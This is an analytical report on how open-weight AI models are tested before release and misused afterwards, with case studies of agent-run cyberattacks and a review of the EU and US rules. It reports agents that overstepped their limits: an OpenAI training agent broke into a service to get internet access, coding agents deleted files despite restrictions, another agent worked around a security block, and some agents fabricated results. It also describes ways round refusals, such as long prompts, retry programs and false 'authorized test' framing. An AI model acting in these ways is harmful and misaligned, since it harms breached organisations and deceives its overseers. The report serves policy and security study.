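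Cutting the internet connection can provoke misconduct if the tasks still depend on it. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task with links to files that it couldn't reach. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into the software service to get internet access. A developer that takes its tests offline should therefore check that each task can still be done. Otherwise, it may conclude that an agent is dangerous when the problem was a broken test.

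A simulated internet avoids the risk to outsiders, but models may recognize that it is simulated, as Anthropic's newer ones did. Access to a short list of approved real sites is more realistic but also riskier, since OpenAI's agents got out through the approved service that supplied them with software. Live monitoring helps if it can stop a run before it does damage. AISI had only general security monitoring and noticed the problem three days after the first unsanctioned action.

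The best compromise depends on what the test is for. In a capability test, developers already push the agent to do the most harmful things it can, so running the test offline loses relatively little realism, provided the agent has the tools it needs. A propensity test needs ordinary tasks and a believable setting, but none of the tasks has to involve an attack. Developers can therefore run hacking exercises offline and study everyday behavior by giving the agent limited, closely monitored access to real services.

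A developer that plans to publish weights could also host the model first and spend a few weeks or months comparing its tests with real sessions, much as AISI did with its employees' records. Moonshot and Thinking Machines have allowed a week or two before publishing, which is little time to notice a rare fault, trace its cause and retrain the model.

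## What has been seen in the field after release

After a model is released, outsiders learn about its behaviour mainly from attackers who leave their files exposed and from users who post about agents that went wrong. By early December 2026, security firms had described several real attacks that used models from developers who publish their weights. Only one clearly involved copies that the attacker ran privately. The others are better evidence about scaffolds and weak safeguards than about downloaded weights.

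### A DeepSeek agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who used a DeepSeek model as a hacking agent. The attacker ran the model through Hermes Agent, open-source software that gives a model a command line and lets the user direct it through the messaging app Telegram. The attacker had added instructions for getting past a model's refusals and a tool for finding machines exposed to the internet.

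Unit 42 recovered the record of one session from May 7, 2026. The agent began with a program that had a known flaw and found 84 installations, one of them vulnerable. Its attack failed because of how the owner had configured that installation. The agent then dropped the program as too rare, compared how widely ten product families were used, and picked a new target. China alone had 25,209 exposed installations of it. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 of those and found three vulnerable versions, but no way in without a login. The record ends after the agent scanned more than 50 others, also without success.

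The same person also attacked organizations by hand, and those attacks worked. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes the operator as sending one instruction and walking away. Unit 42, in a report that RSOC dates to July 30, writes only that it could not recover any further instructions. The agent clearly chose targets and tried attacks without step-by-step orders, but the record doesn't rule out that someone was steering it.

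Unit 42 says the agent failed by a narrow margin, because targets with weaker settings would have let it in. The numbers are not enough to confirm or refute this. If the roughly 40 machines had been independent trials, 40 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Even at 1%, an agent that tried all 25,209 installations would break into about 250. But the machines all ran the same program, so a single common setting may have protected most of them.

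The attacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so the case doesn't show what happens when people download the weights. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and cut the attacker off. The attacker had also set up OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. However, Unit 42 couldn't recover any Codex conversations, and it found that the folders Codex had permission to use correlated with the campaigns that succeeded, so a hosted American model may have helped with the manual attacks.

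### The same combination against 19,979 servers

Four months after that report, a similar set-up did far more damage. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) describes an agent that took over 1,093 servers in four weeks. The servers ran Metabase, a program companies use to look at their own databases. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026), the agent targeted 19,979 Metabase servers, so it succeeded against about 5.5%. It ran on DeepSeek's deepseek-flash model in Hermes Agent, and the recorded bill for the model was about $27.

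The operator, whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, had little skill. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026) covers nine days of the operation, during which the operator couldn't find the agent's output files but still obtained an insurer's customer database. The agent wrote the scanning and attack programs, but it was far from independent, since the operator typed 1,801 orders in those nine days, about 200 a day.

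The agent did best where it could try one known weakness on thousands of machines. SOCRadar found no case of it exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It did less well against selected organizations. Of 14 that SOCRadar analysed in depth, the agent fully breached two and partly breached three, four resisted, and it carried out only reconnaissance on the other five. Ordinary precautions stopped it several times. It wrote 11 programs to defeat one-time login codes, and all failed.

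BabidiGhost's results don't prove that DeepSeek's models had become better at hacking since May. An agent with a 5.5% chance of success per machine would fail on 40 independent machines in a row about 10% of the time, so the attacker in Unit 42's case might have stopped too soon. The two agents also attacked different software, and BabidiGhost's received far more human direction.

The bill and an API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) suggest that BabidiGhost also used a hosted service. Somebody revoked the key on November 14, and SOCRadar treated that as the end of the operation in its first report. But evidence from a second server showed that the operator was still giving orders on November 25. Revoking the key interrupted the operation at most, and an operator running a private copy of the model would have had no key to revoke.

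### Two weeks inside a telecom company

*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, based on research by the firm Malbear Labs, that another DeepSeek agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organizations that used its data centre. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash in a scaffold the attacker had built. A prompt of about 78,000 characters instructed it to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

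The operator chose the target network, ruled three machines off-limits and otherwise sent short messages such as "Go on". The agent got into the provider's systems through a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, then reached machines connected to several internal networks. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to.

That last step is important because scores on UK AISI's undefended range, "The Last Ones", can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. This agent kept going when it was blocked. How much data it took is less certain. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear doesn't say in the post whether the firm checked such claims with the victims. BabidiGhost's agent fabricated results at least once, so an agent's own report of what it stole is poor evidence.

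Mascellino's account of Malbear's findings does not establish whether the attacker called DeepSeek's service or ran a copy of the model. Both were possible, because the weights of DeepSeek's recent Flash models are public.

### BOSSAI and locally run models

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on November 4, 2026, describes the only case known to involve private copies. A lone operator in Taiwan built a system of 12 agents, called BOSSAI, and aimed it at hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, including the theft of medical and personal data.

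The operator first tried commercial models. They helped build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese commercial models with open weights also refused and lectured the operator on the law. The operator then switched to abliterated models, which had been modified to remove their refusals, and ran them locally.

Acronis describes those models as less effective and short of computing power. More generally, its investigators recorded agents that made mistakes, invented facts and produced more output than one person could handle. The agents had orders not to bother the operator, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as outside their task.

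BOSSAI supports both sides of the argument about refusals. Refusals hindered the operator, who ended up with worse models and limited hardware. But they didn't prevent the campaign, because the operator could get a version of a model without them. Refusals should also hinder attackers less over time as better open-weight models appear and people strip out their refusals, unless the best models remain too large for an attacker's machines.

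The refusals were also weaker than they look. Acronis doesn't know what the commercial models would have done if the operator had forged a letter authorizing the work. In the telecom case, a long prompt was apparently enough to prevent any refusal. FAR.AI needed only a few lines of text to get past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. With a better prompt, BOSSAI's operator might not have needed abliterated models.

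### Attacks in which the model is unknown

On December 1, Microsoft described an attack on an unnamed internet provider. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the intruder was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command, and later gained a foothold on three more servers within 13 minutes. After each failure, the intruder switched accounts, tools or routes and tried again.

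The compromised machines had contacted a server that ran CyberStrikeAI, a scaffold made for authorized security testing. Microsoft did not identify a model and could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The speed suggests automation, but it can't show how good any particular model is.

CyberStrikeAI's owner, ThreatBook, discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. Existing copies of an open-source scaffold keep working after it is withdrawn, just as copies of published weights do. In any case, this attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of another tool, ARTEX.

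Other agent-run attacks in 2026 included an extortion operation described in Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026). A human took part in the initial set-up, so "fully autonomous" is an overstatement. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a group of agents working for a financially motivated criminal. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines built around an agent. These cases show that criminals are using agents, but they count as evidence about open weights only if investigators establish which model ran and where.

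Chinese state-linked groups also use AI, and the security firm TeamT5 found that they favour DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving AI routine tasks and using it to develop malicious software. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a decision to attack more. It is also unclear from these findings whether the groups use DeepSeek's own service or run their own copies of its models. A state-linked group could afford the hardware and would have good reason to keep its requests off other people's servers.

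The five best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | What the agent did with little or no direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's case | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Chose targets and tried attacks; broke into nothing |
| BabidiGhost | deepseek-flash | Apparently a hosted service | Wrote attack programs, but on about 200 human orders a day |
| European telecom | DeepSeek Flash | Unknown | Moved between internal systems and worked around a block |
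| BOSSAI | Abliterated local models, with commercial models for building the system | Locally for the attacks | Selected or skipped targets, with many mistakes |
| Internet provider | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Open weights on the defending side

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, while responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. A company investigating an intrusion may want a model to read attack code, internal messages and exposed passwords. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents searched the company's Slack and that one agent called the credentials and server resources it found "LOOT".

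A defender that runs the model itself can keep this material on its own systems, and no provider's filter can wrongly flag the defender as an attacker. In this case, one of the largest providers of hosted models was also the unintentional source of the attack. None of this shows how often open weights help defenders. Defenders who use them successfully have less reason to publish their logs than investigators have to publish an attacker's.

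### Why private copies are the hardest to see

Investigators have three main ways to learn which model an attacker used, and only the third works as well when the attacker runs a private copy. Providers can search their own records, as OpenAI did, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model. Victims can study the commands that reached their machines, but these reveal little about the model, as the internet-provider case shows. Investigators can also examine the attacker's own computer, which may hold evidence of a local model as well as a hosted one.

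Investigators usually see an attacker's computer only because somebody was careless. BabidiGhost left a home directory open to the internet, and Malbear found the telecom attacker's files in a routine search for exposed directories. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed the operation by starting a file server in the wrong folder. More careful attackers are presumably missing from the evidence, whichever models they use.

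Even captured prompts can be one-sided. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The study covers cloud-based AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many attackers run their own models.

Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns on hosted models and 100 on private copies, and investigators identify the model in 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. The investigators would then know of 20 hosted campaigns and five private ones, and might conclude that attackers use hosted models in 80% of campaigns when the true share is half.

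Private copies may also be genuinely rare among criminals so far. If a hosted model costs $27 for a campaign and a prompt can override its refusals, an attacker has little reason to buy or rent expensive hardware. If DeepSeek made its service much stricter, attackers could switch to running the weights themselves or pay another company that hosts them, so publishing the weights limits how much DeepSeek could achieve with tighter controls.

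All the firms that investigated these attacks sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to emphasize how capable the agents were. Unit 42's report, for example, lists the Palo Alto Networks products that customers can use against the threat. But Unit 42 and Acronis also published the agents' failures, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

The largest collection of cases in which agents overstepped in ordinary use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected posts that contained screenshots of AI sessions or links to shared conversations. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October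 2025 and March 2026.

The study counts more behaviour as "scheming" than most readers would expect. An incident qualifies if it shows scheming or "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes misalignment without any concealment. The researchers scored each report out of nine, kept those with at least five points, and merged reports of the same event. In one kind of incident, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

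These transcripts come from actual use, so the agents' behaviour can't be a response to an artificial test. That answers one of the main objections to experiments on scheming. The study is good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers searched for words related to scheming. The sample therefore leaves out nearly all sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also leaves out people who don't use X, companies that don't disclose their accidents, and users who never noticed a problem. The last omission matters in a study of covert behaviour, because if an agent successfully hides what it did, users won't know to report it.

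Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. Posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a 2.9-fold rise. But the number of people using agents, and the time each agent spends working, may also have grown. Five times as many sessions would produce five times as many incidents even if the agents hadn't changed. Researchers would need to know how much people used agents each month to separate these explanations.

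The method is also biased towards hosted models. The researchers regard shared links as more reliable transcripts because users can't doctor them, but these links come from chatbot services such as ChatGPT. People who run a model on their own machine usually can't share such a link, so an incident there can enter the data only if they post a screenshot, which is easier to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that Claude Opus lied to Gemini about a video that Gemini wouldn't transcribe, and both are hosted models. The total of 698 therefore can't be used to estimate how often open-weight models misbehave.

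Attackers' files provide some of the best evidence of how models with public weights behave when working unsupervised. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied exposed its owner's API keys and target lists while carrying out a routine order. BabidiGhost's agent reported results it had made up. In BOSSAI, agents decided for themselves what their task covered. An office worker who gave an agent customer records and a long list of jobs would have reason to worry about all three tendencies.

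The logs cover only a few agents. BOSSAI's operator had told the agents not to interrupt, and BabidiGhost's agent ran with a persona file meant to suppress refusals. Either instruction could make an agent more likely to guess or invent an answer, so the error rate for ordinary users can't be estimated from these logs.

### Test scores beside field results

DeepSeek is the only family with substantial hacking results both in closed tests and in the field. In Moonshot's October test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash exploited 85.7% of a set of recently disclosed flaws within three attempts. BabidiGhost's agent, running on a model that its logs call deepseek-flash, took over 5.5% of the servers it targeted. The field result looks much worse, but the two percentages measure different things:

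share of targets taken over = share of targets open to the attack × success rate on those targets

Moonshot's test measures something close to the last term, because every task contained a flaw. In the field, many servers were presumably patched or protected. If 6.4% of them were open to the attack, an agent that succeeded on 85.7% of those would take control of 5.5% of all the servers. An agent with a 50% success rate would get the same result if 11% were open, as would one with a 10% success rate if 55% were. Without a separate count of the vulnerable servers, we can't tell from the field result whether an agent is skilled or mediocre.

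The tasks also differed. Moonshot's test required the model to build an attack, while BabidiGhost's agent could use attack code that was already public, so it may have needed less skill. The name deepseek-flash doesn't identify a version, so the model behind it may not have been V4.1-Flash.

Benchmark results for scaffolds also don't reliably predict which ones attackers will use. On the everyday tasks in ShellBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in Hermes than in any of the other four scaffolds, but two of the attackers chose Hermes for their DeepSeek agents. They may have wanted its Telegram controls or its ready-made instructions for getting past refusals, neither of which would raise its score on a test of office work. A developer that tested only the scaffold with the highest average score could miss the one that criminals prefer.

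The telecom intrusion is the closest match to AISI's range, since both involve moving through several connected networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro had trailed older hosted models on that range, but the intrusion suggests that its score is a poor upper limit on what a DeepSeek agent can do in a long attack. The case can't show how far off the score was, because so many conditions differed. The field agent had more than two weeks and an operator who checked its progress, whereas an agent on the range has a fixed token budget and no help. The field agent also chose among whatever weaknesses the provider had.

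Refusal rates in the field are hard to compare with those in tests, even when the logs contain exact numbers. BabidiGhost's agent sent 5,779 requests to the model, and 41 refusals (0.7%) remained after a program between the agent and the model retried refused requests. If DeepSeek refused 20% of requests at random and the program tried each one up to three times, the final refusal rate would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A model that looked fairly cautious in a test with one attempt per request could therefore produce almost the same record in the field. This is a rough estimate, because in practice a model would refuse some requests more consistently than others.

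There is even less to compare for the other families. GLM-5.2's documented field use is in Hugging Face's defence, which doesn't measure attack skill. The attacker in Unit 42's case had configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models but barely used them. BOSSAI's poor results with abliterated models fit David and Gervais's finding that some altered copies lose the ability to work as agents, but the operator's limited hardware could explain the results equally well.

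The attackers' files could support a better comparison because they contain the instructions, tools and transcripts, most of what a tester would need to rebuild the configuration in a sandbox. If the investigators also identified the exact model version, a tester could download those weights and run the agent on a copy of the same network, once with the flaw present and once with it fixed. Comparing the two runs would measure the agent's skill separately from the weakness of its targets. This would be easier with published weights, because a provider may have changed or withdrawn a hosted model by the time the investigation ends.

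## How test results enter release decisions and rules

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights relies mainly on test scores, because evidence from real-world use of the published weights comes only after the decision. The developer also needs something to compare the scores with, and the choice of comparison can reverse the decision.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download, or by the absolute risk the model poses. A strong argument for using marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face, and it deprives people of the model's benefits. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases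 because it could do little after releasing the weights. Thinking Machines also judged Inkling mainly by marginal risk.

A rule that compares new models with the best downloadable one becomes looser each time a developer publishes a better model, because the baseline rises. Suppose a government institute has a hacking test with 100 tasks and considers any model that solves 60 dangerous. The best downloadable model solves 42. Five developers then follow the same rule, which lets them publish a model if it solves at most five more tasks than the best downloadable one.

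| Release | Tasks solved | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 58 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 62 | 4 | 20 |

All five releases comply with the rule, but the fifth crosses the danger line. If the test has a margin of error of five tasks, each developer could also truthfully report that its model was not measurably better than the last one. OpenAI's researchers describe this problem in their own paper and want developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

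An absolute limit of 60 tasks would have stopped E. But if E's developer had ignored the limit and released E anyway, a sixth developer whose model solved 61 tasks would have to withhold it even though anyone could download E. Freezing the baseline at 42 would be too strict, because a five-task allowance would then have stopped B, which scored well below the danger line.

The absolute limit makes more sense for any model that would be the first to exceed it, and the marginal standard for models that follow. A later model with the same score can still add risk. OpenAI's researchers note that scores don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it makes things up. Many more attackers could use a model that solves 61 tasks on a laptop than one that needs a rack of servers to do the same.

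### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. Thinking Machines lists three options short of publishing the weights: monitored access to a hosted model, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each step, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports. A developer could offer the three in that order and publish the weights last.

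Through monitored access, a developer can see which scaffolds people attach to the agent, what jobs they give it and how often it goes wrong. Monitored access also produces far more sessions than a sandbox. If an agent does something destructive once in 10,000 jobs, it has to run about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance that this happens at least once. A popular service can reach that number much more easily than a test team, but someone still has to detect the failure when it happens.

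With hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain the model without receiving its weights. The developer can see their data and test the retrained copies, for example to check whether ordinary business data weakens the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage before releasing the weights would usually leave the training data unrestricted, so that it could observe realistic misuse.

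Vetted defenders can try the model on their own networks, which have the alarms and security staff that most cyber ranges lack. They can fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers get the model, and the developer learns how long the fixes take.

These stages are much better at revealing accidents than attacks. A criminal who expects the weights next month has good reason to wait rather than reveal a method to a provider that keeps logs. A hosted period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody will misuse the published model.

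Casper and colleagues also describe technical options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. In a split deployment, users run part of the network and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part, especially if it is small. Developers could instead lock a model to particular secure hardware, but this would be impractical for many users. They could also publish the model in encrypted form, which so far works only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

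Thinking Machines concedes that stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. A rough formula shows how much delay a stage can justify:

value of a stage = (chance of a serious fault × chance that the stage reveals it × damage avoided) − benefits lost by waiting

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious fault, the sandbox stage would reveal it 60% of the time, and catching it would prevent 100 units of damage. The stage then prevents 3 units of damage on average. If each month of delay loses half a unit of value, the stage is worthwhile as long as it lasts less than six months. But if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after two months, testing can no longer prevent most of the damage, and further delay mainly adds to the loss. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 about a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3, so a developer can't count on having six months.

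Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today may become safer to publish as defences improve. It may also become publishable under the marginal standard, without making anyone safer, because a less careful competitor published first.

### The European Union's rules

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't specifically mention retrained copies.

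Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It applies to developers anywhere in the world who make a model available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face (De Gregorio, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

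The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details what its signatories promise on safety and security. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and the listed methods include fine-tuning. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer plans to distribute the model, and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

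A signatory probably could not do all this for published weights without testing a retrained copy. But the Code sets no minimum budget or number of scaffolds. A developer that assumes an unskilled attacker, as Meta did for its Code World Model, could justify a weak test.

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it normally requires developers to use independent outside testers as well as their own. Z.AI's security partners had access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the company published the weights.

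Signatories also promise to monitor their models after release. Logging requests doesn't help once people run private copies, but some of the other suggested methods still work, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. These searches could find an abliterated copy on Hugging Face, but not one that a criminal runs privately. De Gregorio criticized an earlier draft because its monitoring duties did not address the risks of weights already in circulation, and the final version only partly fixes this problem.

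Three other provisions fit published weights badly:

- A signatory acting in good faith may send the EU's AI Office its full report up to 15 business days after release. It must explain at once why it considers the risk acceptable, but the detailed test results can arrive three weeks after the first downloads.
- If the risk becomes unacceptable, the remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. None of these reaches existing copies.
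- Signatories must refresh the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. Published weights stay the same while other people's scaffolds improve, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to update.

The Code mostly judges absolute rather than marginal risk. Signatories define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin for, among other things, poor elicitation and later improvements in capability. They are exempt from some duties if a model is about as safe as a reference model, but the reference must generally have gone through its own full assessment or predate the Code. This requirement makes a chain like the one from A to E harder to build.

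The biggest gap in the EU's code of practice is in who has signed it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Thinking Machines, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI aren't on the list. The EU AI Act still binds these companies if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

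The main change in 2026 was that the European Commission gained enforcement powers. Since August 2 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a provider to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Days before that date, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

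By the end of August the AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission didn't publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes the leading Chinese developers. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Early enforcement has thus concentrated on agents that escaped from tests, most of them hosted or internal models.

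### American and Chinese rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they deploy them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law doesn't prescribe tests of fine-tuned copies or require developers to track what other people do with published weights. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish a very capable model without being subject to those duties.

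Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computing used for retraining when determining which models it covers, but that its core disclosure duties still begin at deployment. That timing suits a hosted model, which the provider can change if the disclosure reveals a problem, but it is too late for a model with published weights. An Illinois law also covers development.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires published safety plans and incident reports but not worst-case fine-tuning. Approval windows for new models were still voluntary in July 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

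China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public there. Continuing duties therefore fall on whoever runs the service, who may not have developed the weights. Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning, but it is voluntary.

China could also restrict the weights. In August, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) warned that Chinese companies seeking approval in Europe might face limits on sending frontier weights abroad. Such limits would affect who gets a model but wouldn't improve testing. Z.AI and Moonshot still published new weights that autumn.

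### What developers promise in their own policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' own safety policies. Each policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and commits the company to testing whether a model is approaching one. The company also promises to strengthen safeguards and tighten security for the weights if a model crosses a threshold.

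A company can't protect weights from theft if it publishes them. These policies therefore amount to a promise not to publish the weights of models above the threshold, whether or not the promise is explicit.

A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was little evidence it was doing so. The later gpt-oss study is evidence that it did so for one release. A commenter on the essay recalls that in 2022 a team starting work on dangerous-capability tests considered them "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of the tests.

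### Whether to withhold dangerous weights

The main reason people give for withholding weights above a danger threshold is that publication is irreversible. Few of them want a permanent choice between open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. De Gregorio would restrict particular capabilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of the model open. Moonshot tried to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of it survived, which suggests that restricting particular capabilities is difficult.

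The opposing camp argues that hosted models aren't safe either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker told the models that the work was an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the attacker got past the objection with milder wording. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into securing computer systems.

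The case is good evidence that refusals fail on hosted models too. It is a weaker argument for publishing everything, because a hosted provider that learns of such an attack can search its records and close the account. Uren says the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine, but doesn't cite a test.

Chatham House opposes a British ban on Chinese open-weight models because it would hurt firms that can't afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It would prefer that governments improve their ability to evaluate models from any country. Open models are also useful to defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 when responding to the July break-in.

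Much of this disagreement is about whether a threshold can work when some leading developers don't accept it. If they all did, withholding weights could keep a capability from attackers for years, but if one refuses, the delay lasts only until that company's next release. Even a few months can be useful, as they were for the defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Both camps need to know how dangerous the most capable version of a model is. Otherwise, supporters of a threshold can't tell whether a model has crossed it, and defenders can't tell what to prepare for. Another commenter on the former OpenAI employee's essay points out that nobody has built the most capable version yet when the model comes out. Testing the strongest version the developer can make still gives a closer estimate than testing the one it ships.

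### What a useful test report would state

Because the maximum is out of reach, readers need to know how hard the testers looked for it and how long their answer is likely to last. For the hypothetical Heron, whose released version solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Heron |
|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Four scaffolds, with a command line and browser; ten attempts per task at up to 50 million tokens each |
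| Spending on elicitation | $400,000 of computing and six weeks' work by three specialists |
| Score as released | 12 |
| Score with refusals removed | 19 |
| Best score after further training and a search for better scaffolds | 24 |
| Best downloadable rival after the same treatment | 23 |
| Danger line, fixed before testing | 30 |
| Expiry date | Four months after the test |

The amount spent shows which attackers the result covers. A score of 24 after spending $400,000 is fairly reassuring about a lone criminal but much less so about a state. Giving the rival the same treatment avoids the unequal comparison in the gpt-oss study, and publishing the danger line provides the clear criterion that METR found that study lacked.

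The expiry date for Heron's result depends on how far its best score, 24, is below the danger line of 30. If better scaffolds and cheaper computing have been adding about one task a month to similar models' scores, Heron would reach 30 in six months, so an expiry date of four months leaves some margin. The result should expire sooner if, for example, a retrained copy scores well above 24 or a real attack uses a skill the testers thought Heron lacked. The European Code already has signatories state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold, which is close to an expiry clause.

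Most of that information goes to the AI Office, though. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI, for example, described its fine-tuning method only in outline and did not release the dangerous copies. But the entries in Heron's table would give an attacker little practical help.

Once the result expires, anyone with enough money can repeat the test, because the weights are public. A higher score couldn't undo Heron's release, but defenders would learn which attacks to expect, and the next developer would have an up-to-date baseline.
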